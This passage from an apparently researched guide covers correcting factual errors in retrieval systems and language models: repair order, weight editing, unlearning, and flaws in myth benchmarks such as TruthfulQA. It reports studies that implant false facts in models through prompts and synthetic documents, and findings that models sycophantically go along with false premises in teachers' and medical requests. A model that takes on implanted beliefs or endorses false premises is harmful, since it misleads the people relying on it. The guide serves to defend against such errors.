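| Correlation between reports from one source | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports |
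|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 |

Counting each source once is correct only in the last row. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, this instruction moved the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol away from the correct probability. The mean squared error rose by 0.044 from almost zero, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points (√0.044 ≈ 0.21).

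For Claude Haiku 5.5, the same instruction raised the error when the reports were independent and reduced it by about the same amount when they were copies. Developers should test such an instruction on the model they use, with both independent and copied reports, before adopting it.

Warnings about sources have a similar drawback. In experiments by Kanaan and colleagues, a short warning reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29 to 7 percent, but its correct responses to genuine notices fell from 89 to 48 percent. A research tool that reacted to warnings the same way would avoid many false claims but also fail to report many true ones.

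Grouping will also miss some dependence between sources, especially when journalists have added their own material to a press release. If an answer describes two sources as independent, that should therefore mean the system found no link between them, and the answer should state this when the claim is important.

### When to prefer an authority

It is reasonable to rank an authority above other sources when it is the original source, with direct access to the fact. A legislature's website is the best source for the text of a law, and a regulator that measured a river's nitrate levels is a better source for them than a newspaper.

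A source's good track record also counts when nobody has time to trace a claim. Suppose one source is right about yes-or-no questions 95 percent of the time and several others are right 60 percent of the time. The odds in favour of an answer are 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, if it comes from the strong source, and 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, if it comes from a weak one. Even if the weak sources are independent, eight of them must agree to outweigh the strong one (1.5⁷ ≈ 17 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 26). If they copy one another, they can't outweigh it however many there are.

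A source's track record has to be for the same kind of claim, though. A medical journal's reputation is little evidence of its reliability on computer vision, and a company's figures on its own pollution deserve more caution than its opening hours. A ranker should also use the record of whoever established the fact. In the river example, the four newspapers may all be excellent, but none of them measured the nitrate, so a ranker should score their articles on this point by the water company's reliability.

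## Correcting an error after release and testing the result

Some errors pass every check and turn up only once people use the system. By then a false claim may be in its original source, dozens of copies, the retrieval index, saved answers and the model's weights. Each needs its own repair, and the order matters because an error left in one place can spread back to the others.

### The order of repair

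1. Correct the first source if possible. Send the publisher the exact sentence, the right version and the evidence. If the publisher refuses or no longer exists, publish the correction somewhere permanent that others can cite.
2. Notify the major republishers, starting with those that other writers copy, such as encyclopedias and news agencies.
3. Delete or label the claim's entries in the retrieval index, including copies. Block the deleted pages' addresses too, or the next crawl will bring them back.
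4. Clear saved answers and summaries.
5. Deal with the model.

These steps can overlap. Publishers may take months to act, but an operator can label an index entry the same day, and should if the claim is dangerous.

Correcting only the first source leaves the error in the copies, because each copy is a separate text. If 40 publications repeated the claim, all 40 are still wrong after the correction, and anyone who counts sources will conclude that the corrected one made the mistake.

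Correcting a Wikipedia article doesn't fix its existing translations, which are easy to overlook and can contain errors that the original never had. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit that pays people to translate articles with language models. Editors found that some of the translations had swapped sources or unsourced sentences. One draft, about a French noble family, cited a book page that doesn't mention the family.

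Wikipedia's editors agreed to block any of these translators who receives four warnings about unverifiable content within six months and then makes another such error. Other editors may then delete the translator's work unless someone takes responsibility for it. This quickly removes many suspect copies, but it may also remove some sound articles.

Many systems store replies to common questions, or have a model summarise documents in advance. Deleting a false passage from the index doesn't change the replies and summaries already written from it, so the operator should clear those too, after correcting the index. If it clears them first, the system could rebuild them from the same false passages. Storing each summary with the identifiers of its source passages lets the operator delete only the affected summaries instead of every summary on the subject.

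Correcting the model comes last because it is slow and the results are uncertain. A good correction should hold when a question is reworded, carry over to facts that follow from it, and leave unrelated knowledge unchanged. The second requirement is often the hardest to meet. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is Britain's prime minister but can't correctly answer a question about who the prime minister's wife is.

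### Supplying the correction at answer time

The least invasive method is to put the correction in the prompt, as a standing instruction or as a passage retrieved for the question. The model's weights stay the same, so its unrelated knowledge is unaffected, and the operator can change the correction at any time.

A model can apply a correction from its prompt to facts the correction implies, but it may abandon the correction when someone argues against it. Slocum and colleagues used prompts to give a model false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. It was right to do so because the facts were false, but if a model has learned an error from thousands of documents, a user who insists on the error might persuade it to abandon a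 true correction just as easily.

Readers can see the source of a correction placed in the prompt and check it, because the model's answers tend to cite that source. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when answers from the unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, agreed with a fact from the prompt, they almost always included where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger treated this as a fault because they wanted the model to present the fact as its own knowledge.

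Telling a model only that a source is no longer valid can lead it to abandon an answer that is still correct. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. The models always chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. The models correctly switched 93.1 percent of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept their original choice only 46.7 percent of the time when that candidate had the highest score.

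When the models were allowed to reason briefly, the second figure rose to 74.5 percent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence improved such answers by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four datasets. A bare retraction label could therefore make a model drop a medical conclusion that several sound trials still support. A better label also states what the remaining evidence shows.

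The system must also detect when a correction applies. A teacher who asks for resources for "visual learners" doesn't name the theory of learning styles, so a search may not find the page that debunks it.

### Fine-tuning and weight editing

Fine-tuning a model on text or questions that contain the right fact makes small changes to many weights. Weight editing involves finding the part of the network that seems to hold the fact and changing only that part.

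ROME, a well-known editing method, treats one matrix of weights, *W*, as a lookup table. The name of a subject produces an internal list of numbers, *k*, and the matrix turns this into an output, *Wk*. To make the output *v*, which leads to the new answer, the method replaces *W* with:

*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying by *k* gives *W′k* = *v*, as intended. The vector *u* is chosen to change the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. Rewording the question slightly changes the input to *k₂*, which gets only the fraction *u*ᵀ*k₂* / *u*ᵀ*k* of the change. A question about a consequence of the fact may not produce an input similar to *k*, so the edit may not affect it.

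Gao and colleagues compared both approaches on Qwen3-32B, using realistic updates such as a company's new chief executive. They tested a newer editing method called AlphaEdit and ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions about each fact. Their own method fine-tunes the model on questions that use the new fact as one step towards another answer. During this training, a copy of the model reads a background story and answers, and the model learns to give the same answers without the story. These are the results when the models reasoned before answering:

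| Method | Right on reworded questions | Right on questions that depend on the new fact | Right on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 13.5% | 3.6% | 92.1% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 97.7% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning on multi-step questions | 97.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% |

Before any update, the model correctly answered 97.0 percent of questions about neighbouring facts. With AlphaEdit, it correctly answered 96.5 percent of the original questions when it responded immediately, but only 17.5 percent when it reasoned first.

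Facts that contradicted the model's earlier training were harder to teach. On a second dataset, which included changes such as making Swedish the official language of Japan, fine-tuning on direct questions reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts from 96.5 to 52.7 percent when the model answered immediately. Even the model trained on multi-step questions sometimes generated reasoning that labelled a new fact "fictional" and went back to the old one. Training it on written reasoning as well as answers helped considerably.

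Correcting a widely copied error may be more like the second dataset than the first, because the right answer contradicts most of what the model has read on the subject. A developer could instead write many varied documents stating the correct fact, like the synthetic ones Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts, but training on them may have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. They didn't test true corrections, which may do less harm.

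Published success rates for weight editing are often too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods, most of them weight editors, on questions that Llama 2 had got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent in earlier work. Earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer and cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. After 1,000 successive edits, the success rate fell to about 10 percent.

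An edited model can also write the new answer to a question, then pick the old one when both appear as options. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* and call it surface compliance. They also found that repeated edits left traces that made later changes harder to reverse, which is a problem if a correction turns out to be wrong.

Better editing of a single sentence may not be enough to correct an error in a model. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that the data used for an edit can't determine the right answers to complex questions. Many different models could reproduce the edited sentence but give different answers to questions that depend on it.

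### Unlearning and waiting for the next model

Unlearning trains a model to make a particular answer less likely. If *p*(*a*|*q*) is the probability the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, training minimises:

average of log *p*(*a*|*q*) over claims to forget − λ × average of log *p*(*a*|*q*) over knowledge to keep

The constant λ sets how strongly training protects the other knowledge.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether a model can be trained to forget claims from retracted papers, using 141 claims from 91 papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget one set, and tested it on both. With one common method, OLMo 3 7B's accuracy fell from 87.9 to 44.6 percent on the set it was trained to forget, but only from 84.6 to 78.5 percent on the other set. The training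 had mostly suppressed the answers to specific questions without removing the claims from the model.

Forgetting carried over better when the researchers trained on the second set, with accuracy falling to 44.1 percent on that set and 54.9 percent on the first. A stronger method on Llama 3 8B cut accuracy on the untrained questions from 76.2 to 12.8 percent, but the model's score on MMLU, the broad exam-style test, dropped from 64.8 to 51.1, a large loss for removing 141 claims. Unlearning also doesn't teach the model the right answer, so the developer still has to supply it.

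The remaining option is to wait for the next training run and use a corrected corpus. This gives a correction the best chance of holding when a question is reworded and of extending to facts that follow from it, because the model relearns the subject from many texts, without a later repair that disturbs its other knowledge. But waiting doesn't help if copies of the error remain in the corpus. "Vegetative electron microscopy", for example, persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

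For most errors, it makes sense to supply the correction at answer time and list it for the next training run. Fine-tuning is worth the risk when the error is harmful and the model often answers without searching. The evidence for weight editing is too weak to justify using it for anything important.

### TruthfulQA and its flaws

Developers need to test their repairs. The best-known test of whether a model repeats myths is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that some people would answer them falsely. Its creators tried their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly. They then wrote more questions without this filter, as *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) explains. The test was therefore partly fitted to the weaknesses of GPT-3, which is no longer available.

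*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated. In the original multiple-choice version, a program could also often find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. The creators replaced that version in 2025 with one that gives each question one right and one wrong answer.

That version has problems too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. It picked out correct answers 68.9 percent of the time without seeing the questions. Negative words helped most, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 pairs in which these features barely help to identify the correct answer.

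Widely used testing software and public leaderboards still include TruthfulQA. Current models come close to the human score on the two-answer version, so it is now of little use for evaluating the best ones. The benchmark's flaws also make small gains hard to interpret, such as the roughly three-point gain from adding web addresses to training text.

### Myths in education and medicine

Newer tests show that how a question is asked can matter as much as the myth it concerns. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on misconceptions about the brain and learning. The models did better than people when asked whether each statement was correct; in most earlier studies, people had accepted 40 to 60 percent of such myths.

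The researchers then put the same myths inside requests that a teacher might make, such as asking which exercises would unlock the 90 percent of the brain that students don't use. The models often answered without mentioning the mistake. Asking them to base the answer on scientific evidence made little difference, but asking them to correct unsupported assumptions helped considerably.

Medicine has the same problem. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with requests that would produce false medical information, even though they had the knowledge to object.

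Direct questions can also give conflicting results. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models about 50 myths. The models accepted between 8 and 24 percent, while people in an earlier study accepted more than half. But Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 178 people in Spain and three models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) a 30-item test about autism, and the models accepted more myths than the people did. A model's good score on myths in one subject is therefore weak evidence of how it will score in another.

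Koopman and Zuccon also tested how retrieved text affects models' answers. One passage from a general web collection lowered Llama 4's acceptance of myths from 8 percent to zero but raised Gemini's from 8 to 10 percent. When the passage argued for the myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65 percent of the myths, Gemini 51 percent, GPT-4o 41 percent and Llama 4 only 4 percent.

### A test with 200 questions

A useful test set combines well-known myths, obscure errors that someone has traced, and findings that later evidence has overturned. Each false claim needs a true counterpart. For example, the test set could pair the claim that droperidol causes more nausea than granisetron with the statement that the trials that remain after retractions show no clear difference.

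The claims should appear in three forms:

- A direct question asks whether the claim is true.
- An implied question asks for help with something that assumes the claim.
- A question with a misleading passage comes with retrieved text that supports the false claim or denies the true one.

None of the questions should reuse wording from the repair, because a model may have learned only that wording.

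Three measures cover most of what matters:

- False claims repeated = answers that accept or rely on a false claim / questions about false claims
- True claims rejected = answers that deny a true claim / questions about true claims
- Citation support = cited sources that support the answer / answers that cite a source

Suppose a test has 100 questions about false claims and 100 about true ones, and every answer takes a side and cites at most one source. With invented results, a repair might have this effect:

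| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| False claims repeated, direct questions | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| False claims repeated, implied questions | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| False claims repeated, misleading passages | 15 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| False claims repeated, all forms | 31 of 100 (31%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |
| True claims rejected | 5 of 100 (5%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Citation support | 120 of 160 (75%) | 126 of 150 (84%) |

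Overall accuracy rises only from 164 right answers out of 200 (82 percent) to 170 (85 percent), because two larger changes partly offset each other. The system repeats about half as many false claims but rejects nearly three times as many true ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the system is used. A tool that gives medical advice might be dangerous if it rejected 14 percent of true statements.

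A system can also raise its citation support score by citing only when it is confident, and the repaired system cited a source in ten fewer answers. If answers without citations count as unsupported, the score rises only from 60 to 63 percent. A misleading passage can also fully support a false answer, so the score measures whether cited passages support the answers, but it doesn't measure whether the answers are true.

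Chance affects the smaller groups most. The overall fall of 15 percentage points in repeated false claims is probably real, because its standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69/100 + 0.16 × 0.84/100), or about 6 points. For implied questions, the fall of 10 points is smaller than its standard error of 12, so it could easily be due to chance. Running each question several times would also show how much the answers vary, as answers about bixonimania did.

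### Easy myths and wrong answer keys

Famous myths make a test too easy because the training corpus probably contains many pages debunking them. The 50 psychology myths, for example, come from a 2009 book written to refute them. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text against the myths than for them. A high score may therefore reflect memorized debunkings, and it is weak evidence of how a model handles errors that nobody has publicly corrected.

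Kanaan and colleagues found a difference that fits this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, models rated credible news about two points higher than false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. When newly generated stories replaced the false claims, the gap shrank to 0.4–0.6 points. But this comparison is weak evidence, because a check of 150 generated stories found that most were true and none was verifiably false. A developer can test the explanation more directly by reporting separate scores for famous myths and obscure errors.

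A model can also get a perfect score on a test that contains only myths by rejecting every statement. This was possible with the 50 psychology statements, which were all false. The 200-question test includes 100 true claims, which such a model would get wrong.

The answer key can also be wrong. It marks as false the statements that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups. An informed person could defend either statement, depending on what "stigmatise" and "biased" mean.

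An answer key can also come from the same chain of copied sources as the error. TruthfulQA's reference answers cite sources such as Wikipedia pages, which sometimes contain circular citations. In 2009, someone writing a question about why people overestimated the iron in spinach might well have marked "a misplaced decimal point" as the right answer, because that was the standard debunking at the time.

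Such mistakes can give a less accurate model a higher score. If five of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 percent, while one that has learned the same five errors and is right about everything else scores 100. Correcting those errors in the second model would lower its score, so the developer might undo the correction.

Each answer in the answer key needs to be traced to its original source and carry the date when someone last checked it. When a model's answer differs from the key, a person should check the source before marking the answer wrong. Using another language model to mark the answers doesn't replace this check, because that model may have learned the same error.
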